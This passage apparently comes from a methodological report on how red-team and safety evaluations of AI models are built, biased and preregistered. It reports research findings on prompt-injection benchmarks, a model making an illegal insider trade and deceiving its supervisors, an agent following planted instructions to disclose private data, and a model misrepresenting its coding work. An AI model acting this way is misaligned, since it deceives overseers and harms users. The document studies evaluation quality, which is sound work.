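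About 17% of attacks succeeded overall. A statistical model estimated how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) typically shifted with each choice. The last column shows how each shift would change an attack's chance of success if it started at 17%.

| What changes | Typical shift in odds | New success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction template | 1.16 times | 19% |
| Domain of risk | 1.24 times | 20% |
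| Target model | 1.31 times | 21% |

The choice of risk domain therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model under test. A model may really be better protected against requests about physical harm than about psychological harm, so this result need not be arbitrary. Changing the domain changes what the evaluation measures. The template figure is closer to an author effect, since different organisations wrote the five originals and the rewriting kept most of their structure.

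The 1.16 figure leaves out part of the templates' influence because the statistical model accounted separately for two fixed features of each template: whether the instructions contained examples and whether they defined the harm. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions and 18.7% without them. The researchers did not assign these features at random and used only five templates, so other differences between the templates could explain these results.

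More detailed instructions did not reliably raise the attack success rate. For the best-defended target, naming a specific severe physical harm reduced the rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, apparently because explicit requests triggered refusals that vaguer ones avoided. A company that gave its red-teamers a very precise brief could therefore get a more reassuring result than one that simply told them to look for physical harm, even though the precise brief might test that specific danger better.

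The attacks came mainly from one language model and the scores from another, and no human red-teamers took part. People might follow instructions more loosely than a model, or bring their own ideas to a vague brief, so the effect could be smaller or larger with human red-teamers. Three domains and five templates are also too few to estimate precisely how much domains and templates vary in general.

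Feffer and colleagues gave the same writer different instructions, whereas Landy and colleagues gave different psychologists the same question and compared what they wrote. The Feffer result therefore concerns the person who commissions the prompts more than the person who writes them. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the study with a stronger commercial model as the attacker, success rates rose throughout and the main patterns remained. That model had also rewritten the instructions, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to its attacks. Who the attacker is can clearly matter, since *GPT-Red (2026)* reports that a model trained to write attacks succeeded substantially more often than human red-teamers.

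### Benchmarks that rank agents differently

If several teams' tests ranked the same models in the same order, evaluators could worry less about who wrote them. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Eleven models completed all four. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed less than chance would predict, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

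Some models' safety results differed sharply between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe score, 0.74, on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. But it was the safest model on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of only 0.04 on AgentHarm, but followed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case.

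This is poor evidence about authors, because the benchmarks measure different things. Refusing a malicious user and ignoring a malicious email are separate skills, and the fourth benchmark tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. Four perfect tests of these properties might produce equally unrelated rankings. AgentDojo's results fit this explanation. The models ranked similarly across its four main simulated workplaces, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. However, one team wrote all four workplaces, so the results can't show what another team would have found.

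Comparing AgentDojo with the remaining benchmark, InjecAgent, comes closest to a comparison of authors, because different teams wrote them to test the same risk. Every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the 50 in InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to highly capable agents following all instructions, including hidden ones, but that does not explain why the same agents did not follow the hidden instructions in InjecAgent. The benchmarks differ in their attacks, simulated tools and scoring, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Because the results are at opposite extremes, an evaluator should check both scorers before drawing any conclusion about the models.

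InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the ranking, because ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on it. The low W therefore comes mostly from three other benchmarks, each testing a different risk.

The low and very uncertain generalizability coefficient for the combined safety score in *Safety Under Scaffolding* has the same problem. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, and a model can easily do well on one and badly on another. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.58, though the interval was still very wide. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in individual results, while the software around the model explained 0.5%. Neither figure measures how much results would differ between two teams' tests of the same property.

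### What a single benchmark combines

Even one team's prompts may test several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' results on 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty and each model's position on one or more scales. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, one scale should have been enough to predict which models would pass which items.

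The statistical model predicted results better with three scales than with one. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and had each version predict them. The best one-scale version had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with separate scales for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. The copyright items were the most distinct. Whether an AI model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it has memorised them, which has little to do with its willingness to assist an attack. Separating the other two types still helped after the researchers removed the copyright items, but only slightly.

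The authors' decision to make a quarter of the items about copyright can therefore change which model looks safer. Suppose model A passes 30% of the copyright items and 90% of the others, while model B passes 80% of both. On the full set, A scores 75% and B scores 80%. Without the copyright items, A leads by 90% to 80%. The ranking changes even if every prompt is well written, and anyone worried about weapons would want the scores without the copyright items.

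Stewart and colleagues compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had similar overall ability to refuse. On 13 items, one company's models still passed significantly more often than the other's. When they matched models separately on each of the three types, only one such item remained. Most of the apparent differences between the companies could therefore have come from combining unlike items. The evidence isn't conclusive, because matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences, and there were only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

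The audit used two language models as scorers and counted a pass only when both gave a perfect score. HarmBench's original scorer might have produced a different pattern. No one wrote a second set of items to the same specification, so the results show that the mix of items matters but not that another team would have chosen a different mix.

### Authors and scorers in the same margin of error

A non-exhaustive search of the research literature found no study in which independent teams wrote items for the same dangerous capability from the same brief and a common scorer judged the results, though companies may have made unpublished comparisons. The size of the author effect in dangerous capability evaluations is therefore unknown. The best available substitutes are the 0.099 between prompt sets with different purposes and the large differences between psychologists' materials.

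A rough calculation still helps show where an evaluator's effort would be most useful. The earlier example assumed a success rate of 30%, a standard deviation of 0.10 between authors and a total of 200 items. Suppose scorers also vary, with the standard deviation of 0.155 that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, and the evaluator averages over all the authors and scorers. The total variance then also includes the scorer variance, 0.155² = 0.024, divided by the number of scorers.

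| Authors | Scorers | Standard error | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.187 | ±37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.161 | ±32 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.126 | ±25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.082 | ±16 |

On these assumptions, hiring nine more authors while keeping one arbitrary scorer would achieve little. Averaging over scorers is seldom the right response either, because they differ mainly in what they count as harmful. A company that cares about actionable help with a weapon should state that criterion and choose a scorer that applies it, rather than average that scorer with one that counts any answer as harmful. Choosing the scorer this way would remove much of the 0.155 with little effort.

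The evaluator can then measure the errors that remain. If experts label a sample of each model's responses, the evaluator can estimate the scorer's hit rate and false-alarm rate for that model and rearrange the earlier formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the two models that appeared to comply 46% and 60% of the time, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50% in both cases. The correction depends on the experts agreeing about what counts as harmful, and it becomes unstable when the scorer is barely better than guessing.

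There is no similar way to correct for who wrote the prompts. Experts can judge whether a particular response would help an attacker, but they can't check one author's prompts against a complete list of the ways people might seek such help, because nobody has one. Scoring errors may well be the larger problem in many current red-team results, and they are easier to find and fix, but fixing them would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of author.

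## Choosing items after seeing how models respond

The margins of error calculated so far assume that authors write items without knowing how the tested model will respond. People who write attack prompts usually do know, because they try each draft on a model, keep it if the model complies, and rewrite or discard it if the model refuses. Once they have enough successful prompts, they run the whole set and report an attack success rate. Authors can do this in good faith, because a prompt that the model refuses looks much like a badly written one. But the final set then consists of one model's weak points, and the score depends on how the author selected them.

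### A worked example

Suppose an author drafts 1,000 prompts, and model A has a fixed probability of complying with each. These probabilities could plausibly follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, a standard curve for describing how probabilities are spread. A would then comply less than one time in ten with about a third of the prompts and more than half the time with about 6% of them, and the average would be 20%. The author tries each prompt once on A and keeps the 200 or so that succeed.

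If the author reported that first trial, A's attack success rate would be 100%, which readers would recognize as inflated. A more careful author runs the 200 prompts again and reports the new result. The expected rate is now 33%, although A still complies with only 20% of the drafts on average. A prompt with a 40% chance of success is twice as likely to survive the first trial as one with a 20% chance, so the surviving prompts are stronger on average than the drafts. Their expected success rate is the average of the drafts' squared success probabilities divided by the average probability, or 0.067 / 0.20 = 0.33.

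Suppose model B is as vulnerable as A, with the same spread of probabilities, but different prompts work on it, so success on A doesn't predict success on B. B then scores 20% on the selected prompts and looks 13 points safer than A. With 200 prompts, a standard significance test would usually find this difference significant, even though the two models are equally vulnerable.

Real models share some weaknesses. If r is the correlation between the two models' success probabilities across the drafts, B's expected score is 0.20 + 0.133r, where 0.133 is the variance of the probabilities divided by their mean.

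| Correlation between weak points | Model A on a rerun | Model B | False gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 23% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 30% | 3 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0 |

As the models' weak points overlap more, the comparison between the models becomes fairer, but their absolute scores become less accurate. When the models share all their weak points, both score 33% on the final set, though they would have scored 20% on the drafts.

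The size of the bias also depends on the selection rule. If the author kept only prompts that succeeded in all three tries, A would score 50% on a rerun. If the author kept every prompt that succeeded at least once in ten tries, A would score only 25%, because this rule discards few prompts. If all the draft prompts were equally strong, selection would make no difference.

### Dropping the questions that models can answer

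Developers of capability tests often select in the opposite direction. They want hard questions, so they drop the ones that current models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many academic subjects, screened its questions this way.

The same arithmetic applies when the author keeps questions that a model got wrong. Suppose models answer 80% of the draft questions correctly on average, and the author keeps only those that model A got wrong. A then scores 67% on a rerun, while an equally capable model B with unrelated gaps in its knowledge scores 80%. If B is the newer model, its developer will see a 13-point gain even though the two models are equally capable. If the developer compares A's score with a fixed threshold, A will look less capable than it is. Comparing A with human experts on the same questions does not solve this, because the filter removed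 the questions A was good at, and the experts are probably good at different ones.

Recruiting more authors does not remove the bias either. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the test of the same name, lists so many contributors that no one person's habits could dominate the questions, but every question still had to pass the same kind of filter.

The best evidence on how such filters behave comes from an older generation of language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four public datasets of questions about language and common sense, using each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining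 questions.

The filtered questions were harder for almost every model. On one dataset, which asks how one sentence bears on the truth of another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, and that model was disadvantaged most. All but the weakest models fell several places on questions filtered with their own representations, and none rose.

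Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for part of the instability. When every model scores close to chance, a few lucky answers can change their ranking. Luck would not explain the filtering model's consistent fall, which we would expect from the example of models A and B.

A similar pattern appeared when people, rather than an algorithm, had made the questions hard. In one dataset, crowdworkers had written questions to fool a particular model and could see at once whether they had succeeded, much as red-teamers do. In the two rounds aimed at the model RoBERTa-Large, most other models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below that. If the questions had merely been too hard for it, it would also have scored about as well as guessing. This evidence is thinner because only two of the models in the study had served as targets.

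Filtering also favours flawed questions. Five people had labelled each question in two of the datasets, and they agreed less often on the questions that survived the filter. Agreement fell further as the filtering model got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly raises the share of mislabelled questions in a test set. Suppose 3% of draft questions have the wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 80% of the others correctly. Out of 1,000 drafts, the filter keeps 194 of the 970 correctly labelled questions. It also keeps nearly all 30 of the mislabelled ones, because the key marks a correct answer to them as wrong. The share of mislabelled questions rises from 3% to 13%.

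Humanity's Last Exam does contain such questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which examined models' reasoning on physics problems, reports that 16 of the 99 questions reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and be marked wrong. The paper does not test whether filtering caused these faults, and hard physics questions would contain some errors anyway. A perfect physicist would still fail many of these 16 questions, and a test of dangerous knowledge with as many faults could hide the difference between a strong model and an expert.

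### Test sets made from past failures

AI companies now build some of their misuse evaluations from conversations that earlier models handled badly. One reason is that the older tests had become too easy. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of prohibited content, so the test could no longer detect small improvements. It introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks, whose conversations it described as "representative of production data". Later system cards describe them as representative of *challenging* examples from that data, which is more accurate because the set was built around cases that existing models got wrong.

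OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both results from this hard set and an estimate for ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5 responded acceptably in 82.2% of the difficult conversations about harassment. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns, or one in 1,800, would potentially break the harassment policy.

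The two results have different denominators. The first covers only difficult conversations about harassment, while the second covers all turns, most of which are unrelated to harassment. Dividing one failure rate by the other would therefore not measure the effect of selection. OpenAI also calls the second method experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. Still, publishing both results is good practice, because a reader who saw only the first could easily conclude that GPT-5.5 routinely harasses people.

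A test set built from recorded failures can also accumulate the scorer's mistakes, just as a filtered exam accumulates questions with wrong answer keys. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the apparent decline to requests to translate text containing prohibited content. Its policies allow such translations.

OpenAI's warnings about these sets mostly concern the level of the scores. But in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the earlier models' scores are "intended to shed light on relative performance", and selection distorts comparisons between models too. If the set contains many of an earlier model's failures, that model is in the position of model A and the new one is in that of model B.

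OpenAI acknowledges that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected on prompts that attacker models wrote to break its earlier models. Including an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training helps show whether Astra learned to resist attacks it had not seen. The comparison with older models is still uneven, because the attackers wrote their prompts to break those models.

The comparison between models is especially vulnerable to selection bias in OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as wrong. One measure is whether a model repeats the error the user reported. Because of how the conversations were chosen, an earlier model had made each of those errors at least once, while a new model with the same overall error rate would tend to make different ones. OpenAI reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol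 to repeat the reported errors. Astra also did better on the other measure, whether the response contains any error at all, which is less exposed to this bias.

An author can also select by revising a single scenario until it elicits the behaviour they want to test for. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task finds a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI says it "repeatedly revised" this test to elicit the unwanted behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. If OpenAI made the revisions while watching Sol, some of that difference comes from the revising. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much it explains.

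Results on less selected tasks give a partial check. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI had deliberately chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. Selection could explain the larger gap on the chosen tasks, but the two tests also measure different behaviour. The Codex result still makes it likely that Astra behaves at least somewhat better than Sol.

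### Prompts that models may have seen before

Evaluators often reuse a prompt because it worked in an earlier publication. The new test then repeats the original author's selection, and the published prompt may also be in the training data of the models under test. A model trained to refuse that exact prompt would look safer than it is, while one trained on accounts of another AI complying with it might look more dangerous than it is.

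Researchers examined this with a well-known scenario in which a model working as a stock trader is pressured to use inside information. In an earlier study, GPT-4 made the illegal trade and then deceived its supervisors. The researchers wrote 200 versions with the same meaning as the original scenario, in four groups of 50 ranging from much shorter to much longer. They ran each version 100 times on every model.

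Claude Sonnet 4 refused to help with insider trading in every run. Llama 3 helped in more than 85% of runs on the original published prompt, but in about 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3 helped in none of the runs on the much shorter versions and in about 30% on those only slightly shorter than the original. An evaluator would have judged Llama 3 extremely unsafe using only the original prompt, but almost perfectly safe using only a short version.

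The researchers suspect that the published prompt had entered the newer models' training data and created a local blind spot, but the results do not establish this. The prompt's dataset included a string of text meant to help developers exclude it from training, though developers may not have done so. Prompt length also affected compliance, apart from any special effect of the original. Llama 2 complied more often as prompts approached the original's length, and continued to do so with much longer ones. A much shorter version may also leave out some of the pressure that made the scenario effective.

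Selection is another possible explanation. The scenario became well known because it worked on GPT-4, and a prompt that its authors refined until it worked will often be more effective than a paraphrase of it. If Llama 3 shares some of GPT-4's weaknesses, the original would also outperform its paraphrases on Llama 3, whether or not the model had seen it in training. Repeating the experiment with an equally effective but unpublished scenario could separate the two explanations. Until then, the results are good evidence against relying on one famous prompt, but only weak evidence about why it misleads.

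### When selection is the purpose

Many red-teamers would object that their job is to find flaws for developers to fix, not to estimate a rate. If a red team tries 1,000 prompts and 200 get through, the developer needs to see those 200, and the 800 that the model refused are of little use. A single reliable method of getting help with a biological weapon would be an emergency even if the team had tried a million prompts to find it.

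This defence holds for finding flaws. It also holds for regression testing, in which a company checks that attacks from earlier rounds no longer work, as OpenAI did with Astra. It doesn't matter that the attacks are unrepresentative, because the developer only wants to know whether those particular attacks still work.

Hard sets also save effort. If a model breaks a policy in 0.056% of ordinary turns, an evaluator would need about 180,000 random turns to see 100 violations. A few hundred difficult conversations can contain as many violations, which makes it much easier to study what goes wrong and whether a change to the model helps.

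The results of such a search are misleading when reported as a rate. Finding 200 prompts that work establishes a fact about the model, but "the model complies with 33% of harmful requests" is a claim about a population of requests that the selected prompts do not represent. An author who recorded every draft could report that 200 of 1,000 succeeded on the first try, which is a fair estimate for prompts of that kind on that model. If the author used earlier drafts to improve later ones, the figure describes the whole search, and comparing another model would require a similar search against it.

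### Selecting on one model and measuring on another

Rerunning the kept prompts lowered A's score from 100% to 33% by removing the luck of the first trial. Some bias remains because those prompts suit A better than the average draft prompt does. An evaluator comparing A with B should therefore select prompts using a third model.

If the third model's success probabilities correlate at 0.5 with those of both A and B, then A and B will each score 27% on the selected prompts, and the comparison will be fair. But if the third model is an earlier version of A, the correlations might be 0.8 with A and 0.3 with B. A would then score 31% and B 24%, although they are equally vulnerable. Phang and colleagues found that filtering hurt a model disproportionately when the filter came from the same base model, and they advise against measuring a test's difficulty on a model used to build it. Evaluators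 could instead select half the prompts on A and half on B, so that each model is at a disadvantage on one half. In the example with unrelated weak points, both would score 27%.

These methods make the comparison fair but leave both scores too high. To correct the scores, the evaluator can keep the rejected drafts and test the models on a random sample of them. Model A would comply with about 17% of the 800 rejects and 33% of the 200 selected prompts. Weighting the two groups by their original sizes gives 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 20%, the true average for the drafts. This takes little extra work because the author has already written the rejects, but it is possible only if they are still available.

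Another approach is to repeat the search for every model. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers converse with each model and adjust their strategy to its answers, so each model faces attacks fitted to its own weak points. OpenAI reports the results for different numbers of attempts, so readers can see how much searching each result took. The attackers may still be better at breaking models similar to those used to develop them. An evaluator can reduce that advantage by fixing the selection rule before the first trial and withholding some items from everyone who tunes the attackers.

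## Preregistering the item set

An evaluator who promises to fix a selection rule in advance can still change it after a disappointing first run without readers knowing. Preregistration makes such changes visible. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of their design and analysis, which readers can later compare with the results. Clinical researchers have long had to do this, psychologists adopted the practice in response to the replication crisis, and AI evaluators have only begun to use it.

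### Why flexible choices cost so little with AI models

After seeing results, a researcher can still make defensible choices that change them. Preregistration limits these choices, which are known as researcher degrees of freedom. An evaluator might drop five items that look ambiguous, switch to a stricter scorer or give the model more attempts. Each change may be reasonable, but an evaluator who keeps making changes until the score looks right has in effect chosen the score, perhaps without realising it.

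Suppose a company will add protections if a model succeeds on at least half of a set of tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. If scores on different versions of the test have a standard deviation of 5 points around that rate, any one version has a 16% chance of producing a score below 50%. If the company tries ten independent versions, the chance that at least one score falls below 50% is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. If the versions shared most of their items, their scores would be more similar and the chance would be lower, but still well above 16% unless the versions were almost identical.

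Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that this danger depends on how many defensible choices a study offers and how much it costs to try another. Experiments on people offer many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes each attempt expensive. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but everyone uses the same questions and scoring. Behavioural experiments on AI models offer many choices and are cheap to rerun, since another version takes seconds and costs pennies. The same is true of most dangerous capability tests that evaluators write themselves.

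To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, zero meant no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models scored from strongly negative, meaning that their estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

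The full range overstates how much a researcher could change the result by accident. Some of the differences between models and between questions are probably real, and the extremes of 2,430 results would be some way apart by chance alone. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Still, the experiment shows that readers can learn little from a single result, or a handful of matching ones, unless they know how many others the researcher tried.

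Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is of much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. One reason might be that anyone can rerun such an experiment. Vaccaro replies that rerunning published code reproduces the reported version but reveals nothing about earlier versions. This reply is even stronger for dangerous capability evaluations, because outsiders usually cannot obtain the items they would need to rerun them.

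### What researchers would register

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering experiments on AI models. Researchers name the exact version of each model and the date of access, since a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They record every prompt word for word and fix the settings that control randomness, the limits on length and time, and the number of retries. They also state the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support for the hypothesis. If a language model scores the answers, they register its version and instructions too. They decide beforehand whether to exclude a refusal, retry it or count it as an answer.

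For item writing, the most important part of a preregistration is the history of pilot tests. Researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tried them on and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen versions can be legitimate, but researchers may register the one that happened to give the expected pattern.

Suppose the red-team author in the previous section had registered the 200 selected prompts word for word, along with a scorer and a sample size. The plan would look flawless, and readers could learn only from the pilot history that the author had kept just the prompts that worked on model A.

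Researchers who plan to check their result on other prompts or models list them all in advance and report the result for each. A result that holds on all three planned models is much better evidence than one that holds on three of six when the paper omits the other three. The template also allows staged plans, as long as researchers set the rules for moving between stages in advance. For example, they might commit to using harder items from a reserve set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

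When researchers preregister a study, they attest that they have not started collecting data. This is hard to verify when the model is already available and a full run takes an afternoon. An evaluator could try different versions of the item set, find one that gives the desired result and then register it.

### Committing before the model is available

One solution is to register a plan for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model to come out, so the method cannot have been tuned to that model. This is meant to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

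They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The researchers assumed that people wrote all of them, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, settings and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

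Thomas and colleagues ran these configurations on 14 existing models and registered their protocol on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false result on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of those seven did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Five more qualifying models came out by the end of May. Across all 20 models, a false result on one model did not recur on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

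The registration did not list GPT-5.4 among the pilot models, because that model had come out only shortly before. The paper discloses this omission, and readers can check from its published results whether it matters. The last model the registration listed was GPT-5.3, on which five configurations had produced false results. All five failed on Grok 4.20, so the omission does not change the conclusion.

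It is less clear how much deliberate hacking the protocol would stop. A model that guessed at random on the 100 diary pairs would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of experiments. Many of the false results may therefore have been luck, which we would not expect to recur. Readers can use the published results to compare how often false results occurred with how often they carried over to the next model.

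| Task | False results among all valid combinations of model and configuration | False results that recurred on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 12% (23 of 197) | 26% (6 of 23) |
| Food diaries | 24% (44 of 184) | 27% (12 of 44) |

On the diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. On the reviews it was about twice as likely, though this is based on only 23 cases. Registering a configuration before testing the next model therefore seems to remove most of the advantage of having searched, as preregistration should. But false results would not be rare if researchers were free to search again, since four of the six later models still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

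Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the protocol would hide real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, and found that testing the next model detected the difference about as often as testing the same model again would have. The wait for the next model was short, with a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

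Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could easily adopt this protocol, because they often write tests before they get access to the model. The protocol spares readers a false finding when a p-hack fails to carry over to a new model. But in a misuse evaluation, a new model that resists old attack prompts may be just as vulnerable to others, so a company that registered only a fixed list of old attacks would get false reassurance. It should also register a procedure and a budget for finding new ones.

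### Evaluations that were registered in advance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the institute's own form of preregistration. Before staff get access to a new model, they write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report. The plan covers the threat model, tasks, human or model baselines, scoring and the general form of the expected claims. One purpose is to save time, since the institute may have only a week or two to test a model before its release.

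The AI Security Institute's plan leaves out the final prompts and settings and instead gives guidelines for finding them, because staff need to learn what gets the best performance from each new model. This conflicts with Vaccaro's advice to register every prompt word for word, but an evaluator can easily reconcile the two by fixing the items exactly and registering the search for good instructions as a procedure with a budget. The institute also keeps its tuning tasks separate from those in the final test, so that tuning cannot inflate the score on particular items. However, its plans are internal documents, so outsiders have to trust its account of them.

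The best public example is the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, registered the trial on a public website before the participants started. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts learned which participants had used language models. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using public random numbers from NIST, and registered in advance which numbers to use so that nobody could redraw the groups until they looked favourable.

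Language models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of three core tasks. On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The P value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was 0.025. Without a registered plan, the team could have presented the result from those 128 people as the main finding and reported that AI significantly helps novices grow cells. Because of the registration, readers can see that it was a secondary outcome in a subset of participants.

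Hong and colleagues made several changes to their original plan and disclosed each one. They replaced the main statistical test because too few people succeeded for the planned one to be accurate. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the pipetting exercise so that participants could move on. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success by four-fifths because the supplies they had provided made the original amount hard to reach.

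The last change would look suspicious in most studies, but here the researchers did not know who belonged to which group, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either one. They could still have raised or lowered success rates overall. Blinding of this kind cannot protect an evaluator who tests one model against a fixed mark, because there is no second group and any change to the threshold after the run could decide the outcome.

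Examples like this appear to be rare. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding page written by the developer of a registration tool, reports that a public database of 635 benchmarks contains no entries in its preregistration field. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the database, described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries.

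### A registration for a dangerous capability evaluation

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general procedure for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. The procedure has six phases, from setting goals to writing the report, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third. The final report lists and explains every departure from the plan. The paper applies the procedure to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which show that it can describe many kinds of evaluation but not that it improves them.

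A registration meant to address author effects would need to describe the items in more detail. The table combines ideas from these proposals with the remedies discussed so far, using as its example a hypothetical test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory work.

| Part of the plan | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target domain | Mistakes that a person with an undergraduate biology degree might make in common virology procedures |
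| Authors | Eight laboratory scientists from at least four institutions, none employed by the model's developer |
| Writing rule | Each writes 20 items from the same brief, without trying drafts on any model |
| Exclusion rule | Drop an item only if two reviewers independently find its answer wrong or ambiguous; keep all rejects and test the model on them too |
| Number of items | 160 before exclusions, with no additions after the first run |
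| Scorer | A named version of a language model with a fixed rubric, checked against expert labels on 100 answers |
| Elicitation effort | A version of the model without safeguards; five days of tuning on 30 separate practice items; ten attempts per item |
| Decision score | Add protections unless the whole 95% interval is below 50% |
| Exploratory part | Three days of open-ended testing by experts, reported separately |

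Some of these entries rule out choices that are easy to overlook. The narrow exclusion rule, for example, limits the kind of broad filtering that OpenAI used for TroubleshootingBench.

The preregistration entry should set a minimum for elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, because a developer that hopes for a low score has little reason to try hard. An evaluator who registers five days of tuning and stops after one has to explain why. The entry should also specify whether one success in ten attempts counts as solving the item.

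To set the decision score, an evaluator has to work out beforehand what the test could show. Under the earlier assumptions, eight authors writing 20 items each give a margin of about 12 points, so the model would have to score below about 38% for the company to skip the protections. If the company's experts expect a score near 45%, the test will probably not settle the question, and the company can add authors before paying for it.

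Evaluators seldom publish such rules. According to Manifund, the organisers of a Singapore programme for testing AI products asked participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds, but a reader can work out the decision rule in only three of the 29 published case studies. Most of the case studies were not safety tests of frontier models, and the count comes from someone with a product to promote. Still, it suggests that asking evaluators to publish their thresholds is not enough to make them do so.

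### Committing to items that nobody may publish

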